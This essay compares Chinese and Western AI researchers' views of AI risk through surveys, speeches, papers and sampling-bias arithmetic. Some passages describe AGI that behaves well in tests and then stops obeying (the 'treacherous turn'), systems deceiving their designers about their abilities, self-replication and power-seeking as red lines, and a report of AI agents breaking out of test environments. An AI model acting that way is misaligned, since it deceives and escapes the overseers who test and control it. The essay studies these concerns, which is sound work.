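The wording of a question can affect researchers' answers more than the region they come from. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task. The two estimates should be about the same, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Yet the Asian group's estimate was 30 years for tasks and 104 years for occupations. That 74-year gap is larger than the 44-year gap between Asians and North Americans on the task question. A similar gap between the two questions appeared in 2023, when the estimates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

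Even the way a question is framed can change researchers' forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain dates, and the other half by what date its likelihood would reach certain levels. These questions are logically equivalent, but answers to the first put a 50% chance 34 years away, and answers to the second put it 17 years away.

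Questions about extinction behave no better. The 2023 team gave different respondents, chosen at random, one of three versions.

| Question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Probability that they cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

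Respondents rated extinction through loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI overall, presumably because the wording brought a particular story to mind. It can't be more likely, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

These answers show a regional difference of the same size, with a median of 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. Wording can't explain this, because Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random. But people estimating small probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. And when the team asked about a range of outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the median for the worst outcome was 5% in every region. The surveys therefore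 don't establish that Asian researchers consider extinction more likely, but they are evidence against the idea that only Westerners worry about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to this whole method, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty and keeps them from describing risk in their own way. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. The unstable answers support their complaint about forecasting. But their own open question has a different limitation, since we can't tell from a person's greatest worry how likely they think other dangers are.

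The 3% in their survey also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories and could put one answer in up to three of them. Apart from existential risk, at 3.4%, there were separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Someone who regards all four as fears about powerful AI escaping human control could arrive at a total of up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, which was the largest single category at 10.6%. (The total would be lower if some answers fell into more than one of the four.)

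### Three figures that can all be true

Three figures often appear in arguments about whether Chinese or Western researchers are more afraid of AI, but they measure different things. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% of respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%. In the University College London survey, 3% named existential risk as their top worry. These figures therefore don't show that the Chinese respondents were the most worried and those in the University College London survey the least.

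The same people could have produced all three. Here is an invented population of 100 researchers:

| Researchers | Probability of extinction each gives | Says AI poses an existential risk | Name it as their top worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0% | No | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | Yes | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | Yes | 0 |
| 28 | 10% | Yes | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | Yes | 3 |

Of the 100 researchers, 68 put the probability of extinction from AI above zero and say that AI poses an existential risk. The median estimate is 5%. Ten put the probability at 50%, and three of these ten are the only researchers who name extinction as their greatest worry. The other seven may be more troubled by something already happening, such as deepfakes or job losses.

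These 100 people are invented, but their probabilities almost exactly match these figures from the 2023 survey: 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% gave them at least a 10% chance, one in ten gave them at least a 25% chance, and the mean was 9%.

Zeng and Sun did not ask how large the risk was, so their 68% could fit a median estimate of 1% or 50% equally well. It therefore can't show whether their respondents considered extinction more or less likely than the AI Impacts respondents did. Zeng and Sun also asked specifically about strong AI, while the London team asked about AI of any kind, including existing chatbots and image generators.

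### Whether they worry about different things

The 2019 survey allows the most direct comparison of specific concerns. Zhang and colleagues published average ratings for respondents with first degrees from China and from the United States. Each average in the table comes from between 14 and 68 people.

| Question and scale | Studied in China | Studied in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of preventing AI surveillance from violating civil liberties (0 to 3) | 2.10 | 2.50 |
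| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Importance of preventing critical AI failures, such as blackouts (0 to 3) | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition (0 to 3) | 2.26 | 1.90 |
| Support for research on surveillance for intelligence agencies (−2 to 2) | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Support for research on lethal autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | −1.24 |
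| Support for research on military logistics (−2 to 2) | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Trust in the Chinese government to shape AI in the public interest (0 to 3) | 1.30 | 0.14 |

Most of the differences are small, and several could be due to chance. On alignment with human values, for example, the gap is 0.34 and the margin of error is about 0.35. If anything, respondents who had studied in China attached more importance to alignment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Western researchers care about it. The two groups' answers on critical failures were almost identical.

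The most convincing difference in worry is over surveillance. Europeans rated the importance of the issue at 2.81, well above the Chinese group's 2.10, though the gap between the Chinese and American groups falls just within the margin of error. Those who had studied in China were also slightly in favour of building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, while the other two groups were opposed. Zhang and colleagues asked about the agencies of the country where each respondent did research. For most of those who had studied in China, that was probably another country, so loyalty to the Chinese state does not easily explain their answers.

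A 2024 survey of Chinese students by Corvino and Li complicates this. The students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI. They were younger than the researchers, lived in China and answered five years later, and any of these differences might explain the different result. It would still be wrong to conclude from a few dozen researchers that people from China don't mind surveillance.

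The two groups differed much more clearly in trust. Respondents who had studied in China trusted the Chinese government far more than the American group did, by 1.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They also trusted technology companies more, both Chinese and Western. But the American group trusted the US government (1.08) almost as much as the Chinese group trusted the Chinese government (1.30).

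These answers help a little in judging whether upbringing or workplace matters more. Zhang and colleagues compared the influence of the two on trust across all the organisations they had listed. Respondents who had studied in the United States were about 0.36 points less trusting than those who had studied in China, after adjustment for where they worked. Working in the United States instead of China made a difference of only 0.005 points. On trust, Chinese-educated researchers abroad do not seem to have simply adopted their colleagues' views. The workplace estimate is rough, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way, because so few respondents worked in China.

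The ratings of importance showed a different pattern. Place of education made almost no difference to the average rating across all 13 issues, but respondents who worked in the United States gave ratings about 0.2 points lower than those who worked in China. This gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If it is real, researchers in China were slightly more concerned about AI's problems as a whole.

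Respondents who had studied in China were less familiar with AI safety research, averaging 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.48 for the American group. But 68% of all respondents wanted the field to have higher priority, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference on this between those who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in the United States.

More recent surveys can be compared only loosely. In London the most common worries after malicious use were misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Zeng and Sun's respondents, writing in their own words, most often mentioned uncontrollability. The apparent contrast between Chinese fears of losing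 control and Western fears of misuse may reflect the question, because Zeng and Sun asked only about strong AI, and losing control is an obvious worry with such machines.

O'Donovan and colleagues found some evidence that researchers' expectations about AGI are linked to the risks they name. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If merely mentioning strong AI in a question leads people to think as though AGI were inevitable, the question will prompt more fears about controlling AI in any country.

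### A match between 87% and 86%

Chinese and Western researchers appear equally optimistic in the surveys. In London, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the 2023 Chinese survey on the pause letter, 86% expected large models to affect society positively.

The 87% mainly reflects the answers of people outside China. The figure for everyone else would be about 86% if all the respondents in China had answered favourably, and about 89% if only 60% of those in China had. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents who named a country were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

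But the two teams measured different things. The London figure includes people who thought that AI's benefits and risks were equal, and they might well not call its effect on society positive. The London team asked about AI in general, while the Chinese team asked about large models. The Chinese respondents also included many people outside AI, and they answered in April 2023, more than a year before the London team's respondents. Each of these differences could have raised or lowered one of the figures by several points, so the figures may be close only by coincidence.

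Using a different survey would change the result, and the comparison would be just as poor. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, which makes the Chinese respondents look 18 points more optimistic. But Zeng and Sun found that 68% of their Chinese respondents saw an existential risk, which makes the London researchers look much less worried than the Chinese.

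The regional figures within the AI Impacts survey allow a slightly better comparison, because all respondents answered the same question. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 15% to an extremely good outcome and 30% to a moderately good one, while those who had studied in North America gave 10% and 25%. The Asian group also thought a moderately bad outcome less likely, at 10% compared with 15%. These differences suggest slightly greater optimism among Asian-educated researchers, but each is only 5 percentage points, and the same group gave a higher median probability of extinction when asked about it directly.

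At least 45% of Zeng and Sun's sample saw an existential risk and still wanted to develop strong AI, but researchers outside China also combine hope and fear. *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), by Bao, Calice and Brossard, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 20.6% were simply positive. Among the AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

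The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that these experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. Chinese respondents who expected good things from large models also overwhelmingly supported mandatory rules for them.

Among the general public, by contrast, people in China were about twice as likely as Americans to favour AI in the poll that The New York Times cited. If Chinese and Western researchers differed that much, even these crude comparisons would probably show it, but they could easily miss a difference of five or ten points.

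## What Chinese scientists say in speeches, papers and interviews

Researchers explain their reasons more fully in speeches, papers and interviews than in surveys. The Chinese scientists who have spoken most about AI's dangers disagree about when machines might surpass people and what to do before then. Most of their arguments closely resemble ones made in the West, and some come directly from Western books. Chinese scientists have discussed catastrophic risk for years, but these sources don't show how many of their colleagues agree with them.

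### Whether machines will surpass people

In 2015, Huang Tiejun of BAAI wrote an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram's summary, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to copying the brain, either physically or in software. He thought electronic parts could be better than neurons, and that machines could learn from ever more data, run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

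Huang was mostly hopeful about the result. He thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people could escape their physical limits by merging with it. But he admitted he might be too optimistic, since "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". These hopes were already familiar in the West. In the 1980s Hans Moravec, a roboticist in the United States, had described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had long predicted that people would merge with their technology. Huang ended his article with a line by Alan Turing, rendered in classical Chinese.

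Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning professor at Nanjing University, thought that nobody should try to build such a machine. He and Huang set out their positions in consecutive issues of the China Computer Federation's magazine in 2018. Zhou argued that recent progress had come from narrow AI, that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI, and that its dangers were a reason not to pursue it. Huang replied that humanity could not confine itself to narrow AI for ever, because nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence. Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues summarised the exchange in their 2021 paper on AGI.

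Zhou held both that the field was not working towards AGI and that AGI was too dangerous to attempt, two views that people often treat as opposites. His advice was stricter than the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed. The American computer scientist Bill Joy had made a similar appeal in 2000, when he urged researchers to give up some lines of work altogether.

Other senior scientists thought AGI was a long way off. Zhang Bo wrote in 2018 that existing methods were flawed and that real AI, which would have to understand things, remained distant. Xu Zongben, a mathematician, said in 2020 that autonomous intelligence would take decades more and that the main obstacles were basic problems in mathematics. Both remarks predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the two men expect now.

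Huang's forecast for AGI has stayed near 2045. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, and far faster, and he asked, "What will be left for us to do?" His date is almost the same as the 2047 estimate for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which puts him close to the middle of international forecasts.

### The 2021 paper on AGI

Huang, Gao and their colleagues wrote one of the earliest long discussions of AGI risk by Chinese researchers. Their paper came out of an advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, so its readers probably included people who shape state policy. The researchers complained that universities and companies in China concentrated on developing AI and gave little attention to making AGI safe.

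They traced the danger to three sources.

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If a machine diagnoses a patient and doctors cannot tell which symptoms it relied on, they can judge its reliability only from statistics.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** Their examples were a European rocket lost because a number was too long for the hardware, and a sudden crash on Wall Street that they blamed on a program's faulty assumptions.
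- **Uncontrollable autonomous consciousness.** An AGI that designed the rules of its own evolution could improve itself again and again until people no longer understood it.

Western researchers had already divided the subject in much the same way. Logogram matches the three sources to assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it reliable in unexpected conditions) and specification (giving it the right goals).

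Huang, Gao and colleagues saw no need to fear an AI weak enough for people to control. But they argued that once an AI surpassed people in every respect and became conscious, nobody could be sure it would keep obeying. They compared this to hiring an agent who can make his own plans, and concluded that good behaviour in early tests would not show that an AGI would be reliable later.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*, which they cite five times. Their options for shaping an AI's motives also come from Bostrom, and include giving it direct rules, building in modest ambitions and starting from an agent that already has good motives. They even use his example of a machine that is told to keep people smiling and does so by stimulating their facial muscles.

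In the paper's bleakest sentence, Huang, Gao and colleagues wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be certain disaster. They called for a controlled explosion, with starting conditions chosen so that the result would at least be acceptable to humans. Bostrom has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", and in the next one he asks, in very similar terms, whether a "controlled detonation" is possible. The sentence therefore shows that seven Chinese researchers were willing to publish his conclusion under their own names, but it does not show that they reached it independently.

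The proposals they added are not very clear. They recommended evolutionary algorithms as a possible way to give an AI human values, but then said that reproducing the evolution of those values would be very difficult and that the mechanism would work only in a full emulation of the brain. Logogram also notes that by "consciousness" they sometimes mean an ability to learn as people do, which they want to build, and sometimes whatever makes a machine escape control.

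The Chinese discussion is distinctive partly for its emphasis on consciousness. Zhang Bo has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram thinks he probably means that the AI would have long-term goals, make plans and be aware of its own situation. Western writers on AI risk, including Bostrom, usually argue that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. A researcher who thinks that the danger begins with consciousness, and that today's systems have none, may therefore worry less about them than one who looks only at what they can do.

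### Slower progress or stronger defences

Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, but in an interview in mid-2025 he argued for accelerating defences instead of slowing AI down. When the interviewer asked whether capability and safety were in conflict, he answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for "spear" and "shield".) In the same interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram finds implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

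Huang gave no sign of regretting his signature. A person could consistently support one short pause to let defences catch up and still think that defences matter more in the long run. The idea of developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology is also found in the West, where it is called "defensive acceleration" and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is a well-known advocate.

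Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and three colleagues proposed in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, equal progress makes a 45-degree line. They think that the field is well below that line, and they call the result "crippled AI".

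They mark two danger zones below the line. The "red line" stands for irreversible catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and the "yellow line" is an earlier warning. Developers would need only basic tests for systems that stay below the yellow threshold, but would have to provide much stronger assurance for systems that cross it.

The angle has no precise meaning yet, because capability and safety have no common unit. If a system gains 10 points on each scale, the line rises at 45 degrees. If someone redesigns the safety scale so that the same improvement counts as 20 points, the angle becomes about 63 degrees, though the system is no safer. The law also doesn't specify what to do when safety falls behind. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the line. A laboratory could return to it by slowing its work on capability or by speeding up its work on safety, so two researchers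 could both endorse the law and disagree completely about a pause.

The pairing of progress with safety fits Chinese official language very well, but Western laboratories use it too. The Party often uses the slogan of coordinating "development and security" (发展和安全), in which *anquan*, the word for security, can also mean safety. But Yang and colleagues say that the yellow line should complement and extend the scaling policies of Anthropic, the American AI company, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. According to Logogram, Zhou introduced his law soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph.

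The five red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Andrew Yao helped to convene. They cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. Deception is especially important because if a system can mislead its designers about what it is able to do, they cannot rely on tests to find out whether it has crossed another line. Huang, Gao and colleagues raised much the same problem in 2021.

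Most of the paper is about how to build safer systems. Yang and colleagues sort safety methods into three layers, modelled on the American computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The lowest layer contains methods that roughly fit a model to human values, such as training it on good answers. The middle layer contains ways to intervene in a model, through feedback or by changing its internal workings. The top layer contains systems that would reflect on their own decisions and values. Yang and colleagues placed most language models of 2024 at the lowest of five levels of trustworthiness, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at the second lowest.

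Logogram finds some of this sorting arbitrary and says the framework mostly points to areas of research. Zhou has since described his aim as a shift from making AI safe to making "safe AI", with safety built in from the start. Logogram says the basic training of SafeWork-R1, his laboratory's main example, does not obviously differ from that of other leading models. These criticisms of the research programme do not make Zhou's concern less genuine.

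### Losing control of simple machines

Zhang Bo thinks AI causes problems long before it reaches AGI. Even before ChatGPT, he called AI's unreliability "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", and he pointed to biased algorithms and deepfakes. He divides the history of AI into generations. Early expert systems followed explicit rules and were rigid, while today's systems learn from data but are fragile, opaque and hard to control. He wants a third generation that would combine knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power.

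The American psychologist Gary Marcus has similarly argued for years that deep learning is brittle and needs to be combined with explicit knowledge. Zhang's distinction between misuse and accidents is also common in the West, where AI companies classify deliberate misuse separately from a system's own mistakes. In 2023 Zhang also called for "thorough evaluations and predictions" during the design of AI systems. Logogram compares this to laws in California and the European Union that require developers of advanced AI to describe how they will test for dangers and respond to the results.

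Zhang is unusual in thinking that people may have to accept some loss of control. He has said that anyone who wants intelligent machines must give them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative", and so cannot expect complete obedience. Many Western safety researchers hope to avoid this trade-off by building highly capable systems that people can still correct.

A single quotation can also give the wrong impression of his views. In 2018 he said real AI was far away, which sounds sceptical. In 2022 he thought that deepfake fraud was already serious but dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons, which might suggest that he worries only about present harms. But he has also warned that "if the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them". The three statements are consistent, since someone can think that a catastrophe is distant and still expect it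 to happen if research continues.

"Controllable" (可控) has another meaning in Chinese policy. The title of the advisory project behind the 2021 AGI paper included 自主可控, a phrase that usually refers to technology that China controls itself without depending on foreign suppliers. Calls for controllable AI in Chinese documents may therefore be about dependence on American chips as well as AI systems that don't follow human instructions.

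### Living alongside machines

Zeng Yi was the lead author of the *Beijing AI Principles*, which BAAI issued in 2019. One principle calls for "optimizing symbiosis" between people and AI. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) traces the idea to traditional Chinese thought about harmony and quotes an interview in which Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted". He argued that such principles portray humanity's relation to nature poorly, and that future AI might become conscious or capable of moral choice. In that case, he said, "human beings also need to transform".

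Zeng later proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported him, but others would not accept the words "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The latter is a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy, so the objectors may have disliked its political associations more than the idea of coexistence. The final text, which all 193 member states adopted, instead uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

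Zeng hopes for coexistence, but he also takes the danger seriously. He signed the pause letter, and in his 2026 China Daily interview he put safety first. Andrew Yao does not use Zeng's language of symbiosis in his warning that people could be "eliminated". Huang has described AGI's "core mission" as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines going into space while people watch over the earth.

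Chinese scholars disagree about whether people should put humans first. Zhu found one group who defended that principle and another who argued that Eastern traditions allow a different relation with machines. Western philosophers also debate whether an AI could deserve moral consideration. China seems more distinctive in that a leading AI scientist wrote coexistence into a set of principles and then took the idea to the United Nations.

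Such ideas reach the government partly through policy scholars like Xue Lan, who chaired the national committee that drafted the science ministry's 2019 principles for "responsible AI". Those principles reflect what a group of official advisers could agree on, so they are weaker evidence of what Xue himself or AI scientists think.

### What academic journals publish about AI ethics

A few famous scientists may not be representative, so it helps to look at large collections of papers. Zhu read 262 articles on AI ethics published in Chinese journals between 2011 and 2020, almost all of them in 2019 and 2020. He found them in CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, and coded by hand which issues each one discussed.

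| Issue | Zhu's count |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Equality, including price discrimination | 95 |
| Threats to human agency, including AGI | 88 |
| Responsibility for harm | 58 |
| Security | 50 |
| Freedom | 49 |
| Dependence on AI | 42 |
| Unemployment | 41 |
| Legal questions | 39 |
| Transparency | 37 |

The order of the list contradicts the common claim that people in China do not care about privacy. It also shows that questions about AGI and the place of humans were not marginal, since they fell under the third most common heading. But that heading was very broad, including both whether someone can marry an AI and what would happen if machines surpassed people.

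Few authors analysed sexism or racism in AI systems in any detail, and Zhu found very little about sustainability or about the state's use of AI, such as facial recognition and social credit systems. When authors gave examples of misconduct, they mostly chose foreign companies. Google came up 41 times and Facebook 32, compared with eight for ByteDance and five for Baidu. Zhu suggests that scholars or journals may be avoiding domestic controversy, but he did not test this.

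The articles proposed new laws (69) more often than ethical principles (52), and international cooperation least often (23). Much of the discussion drew on foreign ideas. Of the 110 articles that mentioned an ethical guideline, 43 cited the European Union's data protection law and 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

Only seven of the 262 articles in Zhu's review had an author from the hard sciences. He concludes that computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians were missing from the Chinese debate. That conclusion is too strong, because he took all his articles from journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index. Scientists who wrote about the dangers elsewhere, as Huang and Gao did in an engineering journal, were unlikely to appear in his sample.

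*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Helsinki, corrects part of this. It compares 844 papers by authors at Chinese institutions with 598 by authors in the European Union, all from 2015 to 2024. Jiang included science journals, which supplied 139 of the Chinese papers and 327 of the European ones. She used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label whether each paper discussed each of 29 topics, and labelled 78 papers by hand to check the model.

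Privacy and human autonomy were leading concerns in both regions. The Chinese papers discussed security and uncontrollability more often, while the European papers focused more on transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Chinese authors tended to favor legislation as a remedy, while European authors tended to favor human oversight and ethical product design. Jiang also found that Chinese scientists had begun to write more about severe harms and called for international cooperation more than Chinese social scientists did.

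The contrast over security is doubtful because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety. Jiang gave the model a list of topics, in Chinese for the Chinese papers and in English for the others. The English list had "security" where the Chinese one had 安全性, and by her description the prompt didn't define the topics. The model could therefore count a paper about safety under this topic if it was in Chinese, but not count a paper with the same content in English.

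More broadly, Jiang's checks show that the model did poorly on a large share of the papers. She measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's yes answers that were right and R is the share of true cases that it found. The score passed her threshold of 0.65 in 72.8% of the combinations of topic and group of papers. It was lowest for Chinese social-science papers from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.38. At least 531 of the 1,442 papers must belong to that group, because Jiang had 705 Chinese social-science papers and only 174 papers of any kind from before 2020.

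She then tried to correct the errors, but her method was very crude. For each topic in each of eight groups, she worked out how often the model had been right on the hand-labelled papers, at most ten per group. She kept the model's yes answers only if it had been right at least half the time. If a group had ten hand-labelled papers, five correct answers kept every yes and four removed them all, so one paper could decide whether a topic seemed to matter to hundreds of authors.

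Some of the pattern probably holds despite these problems, because Zhu's hand-coded review also found privacy and agency near the top and transparency near the bottom. Zhu and Jiang searched the same database over partly the same years, though, so their findings are not fully independent. The evidence that scientists' attention to severe harms increased is weaker, because one or two of Jiang's eight groups had fewer than ten papers in total, and the science journals she used cover far more than AI.

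If the finding on uncontrollability holds, it is hard to reconcile with reports that people in Chinese AI see loss of control as a purely American fear. In September 2026, Lin described that attitude among developers at companies racing to overtake the United States. Ethics papers come mostly from other people, who have more time to consider distant dangers and less to lose from slower development.

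### A few voices among thousands

The speeches and papers of Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang show that people at the top of major Chinese institutions could openly express worries about AI's risks, at least in the years when these three spoke. In 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a US congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about these risks, but these few examples are enough to show that he was wrong.

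These statements cannot show how common the worries are. Logogram chose the three scientists because they were among the most vocal about safety, so it is no surprise that all three were concerned. Suppose that only 10% of Chinese researchers feared a catastrophe, and that 10% of them spoke about it in public, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 researchers, the public would then hear from ten who were worried and nine who were not.

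The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the people behind CnAISDA as internationally connected, and thinks the experts this new body has elevated are genuinely concerned about catastrophe. Foreigners can easily find and quote such people. Uneven translation further limits which Chinese views they encounter. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) points out that Chinese outlets quickly translate interviews with Western figures such as Stuart Russell, while English speakers seldom engage with Chinese thinkers on how to govern AI.

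Visiting laboratories only partly solves the problem. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* draws on nine days of conversations there with a group of British and American experts. Visitors can ask follow-up questions, which surveys do not allow. But they mostly meet people their hosts have chosen, and the hosts have an incentive to make a good impression.

Industry researchers often talk about subjects other than AI's societal risks. The themes of ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* include the technology gap with the United States, AI for business and how to get Chinese researchers to take bolder bets. Yao Shunyu of Tencent spoke there about whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. His concern in that conversation was computing power, and his opinion of AI's dangers can't be inferred from it.

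Some company leaders have spoken out, though. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Thorbecke linked safety warnings to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei. Their positions give them an audience that the engineers who work for them do not have.

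## Who gets asked, and what they feel able to say

All the evidence about researchers' views comes from people who agreed to answer questions or chose to speak publicly. Worried researchers may be overrepresented in both groups. If they are more overrepresented in one country than in another, researchers in the two countries will appear to disagree even if their opinions are the same. Those who do speak may also keep some of their opinions to themselves.

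### Who answers

Imagine 1,000 researchers, 30% of whom are worried about AI. An interviewer invites all of them, and the worried ones are twice as likely to accept.

| | Worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share who accept | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Interviews | 60 | 70 | 130 |

Of the 130 interviewees, 60 (46%) are worried. Inviting 10,000 researchers would not help, because it would produce ten times as many interviews and the same 46%.

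In general, if w is the true share of worried researchers and r is their acceptance rate divided by that of the other researchers, the worried share among the interviewees is wr/(wr + 1 − w). A low response rate doesn't distort the result by itself. If everyone accepted 5% of the time, r would be 1 and the interviewer would find the correct 30%. But the distortion can be larger when the response rate is low. If 900 of the 1,000 researchers took part, at most 300 of the 900 could be worried, so the interviewer could not find more than a third.

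A comparison between countries is most distorted when worried researchers are overrepresented more in one country than in the other. Suppose that 30% of Chinese and 50% of Western researchers are worried, and that in both places worried researchers are twice as likely as others to be interviewed. Interviewers would then find that 46% and 67% are worried, a gap of 21 points, which is close to the true gap of 20. But if 30% are worried in both places, and worried researchers are twice as likely as others to be interviewed in China but equally likely in the West, interviewers would find a gap of 16 points when there is no real difference.

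Zeng and Sun spread their 2021 questionnaire partly through their team's WeChat contacts. The team came from two centres that work on AI's ethics and long-term future, so those contacts were probably more interested in strong AI than most people are. Huang Tiejun, who had been writing about superintelligence since 2015, helped to reach the organisations that invited the 63 scientists with academic honours.

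This could have raised the share who saw an existential risk, which was 68%. If the true figure was 50%, people who saw the risk would have had to be about 2.2 times as likely to respond as those who didn't, which is easy to believe. If it was 30%, they would have had to be five times as likely, which is much harder to believe. A questionnaire about strong AI probably also attracted people who wanted it. Those who didn't respond may mostly have thought the subject was fanciful, and their absence would have inflated both the share who saw an existential risk and the share who wanted strong AI.

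O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had published AI papers, and offered no payment. Their 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis included only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. But selection would have had to be strong to explain why only 3.4% named existential risk as their top worry. If the true figure were 10%, researchers with that worry would have to have been only about a third as likely to respond as everyone else.

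The questionnaire was in English, and the team chose whom to invite from English-language papers. This would exclude hardly any American researchers, but Chinese researchers who publish only in Chinese were never invited. The Chinese researchers who were invited had probably read more of the Western debate about AI risk than their colleagues had. If that reading makes people more worried, the survey would overstate concern in China but not in the United States.

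### Who gives interviews

Interviews usually depend even more on personal contacts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. They had invited 182, so 14% accepted, close to the 13% in the invented example. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

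Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues made a point of including people with contrarian views, but they acknowledge that their sample was not random. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how common the worry is among Western researchers.

Interviews like these reach very few Chinese researchers. Field and colleagues counted only five American-owned firms as "frontier AI companies", which excluded DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they held the interviews on Google Meet, which China blocks. For opinion in China, they relied on participants who knew Chinese research communities. One of these, a professor from China, said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

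This is second-hand, and it mixes Weibo users with companies. But asking people about their colleagues does provide some information about those who would never accept an invitation. Here it suggests more scepticism than foreigners usually hear from the Chinese scientists who travel, speak English and attend safety meetings.

Company researchers are hard to reach anywhere. More than three-quarters of respondents to the London survey worked in universities, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to hear from as AI research moves into companies, which have an interest in secrecy. A Chinese company researcher who speaks to a foreigner may have to consider the state as well as an employer.

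### How to detect a hidden opinion

Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain how unpopular governments can seem popular until shortly before they fall. Unlike someone who stays silent, a person who falsifies an answer still fills in the questionnaire and looks like any other respondent.

A list experiment is one way to detect self-censorship. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Russia in January 2015, with about 1,600 respondents.

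1. The researchers divided the respondents into two groups at random.
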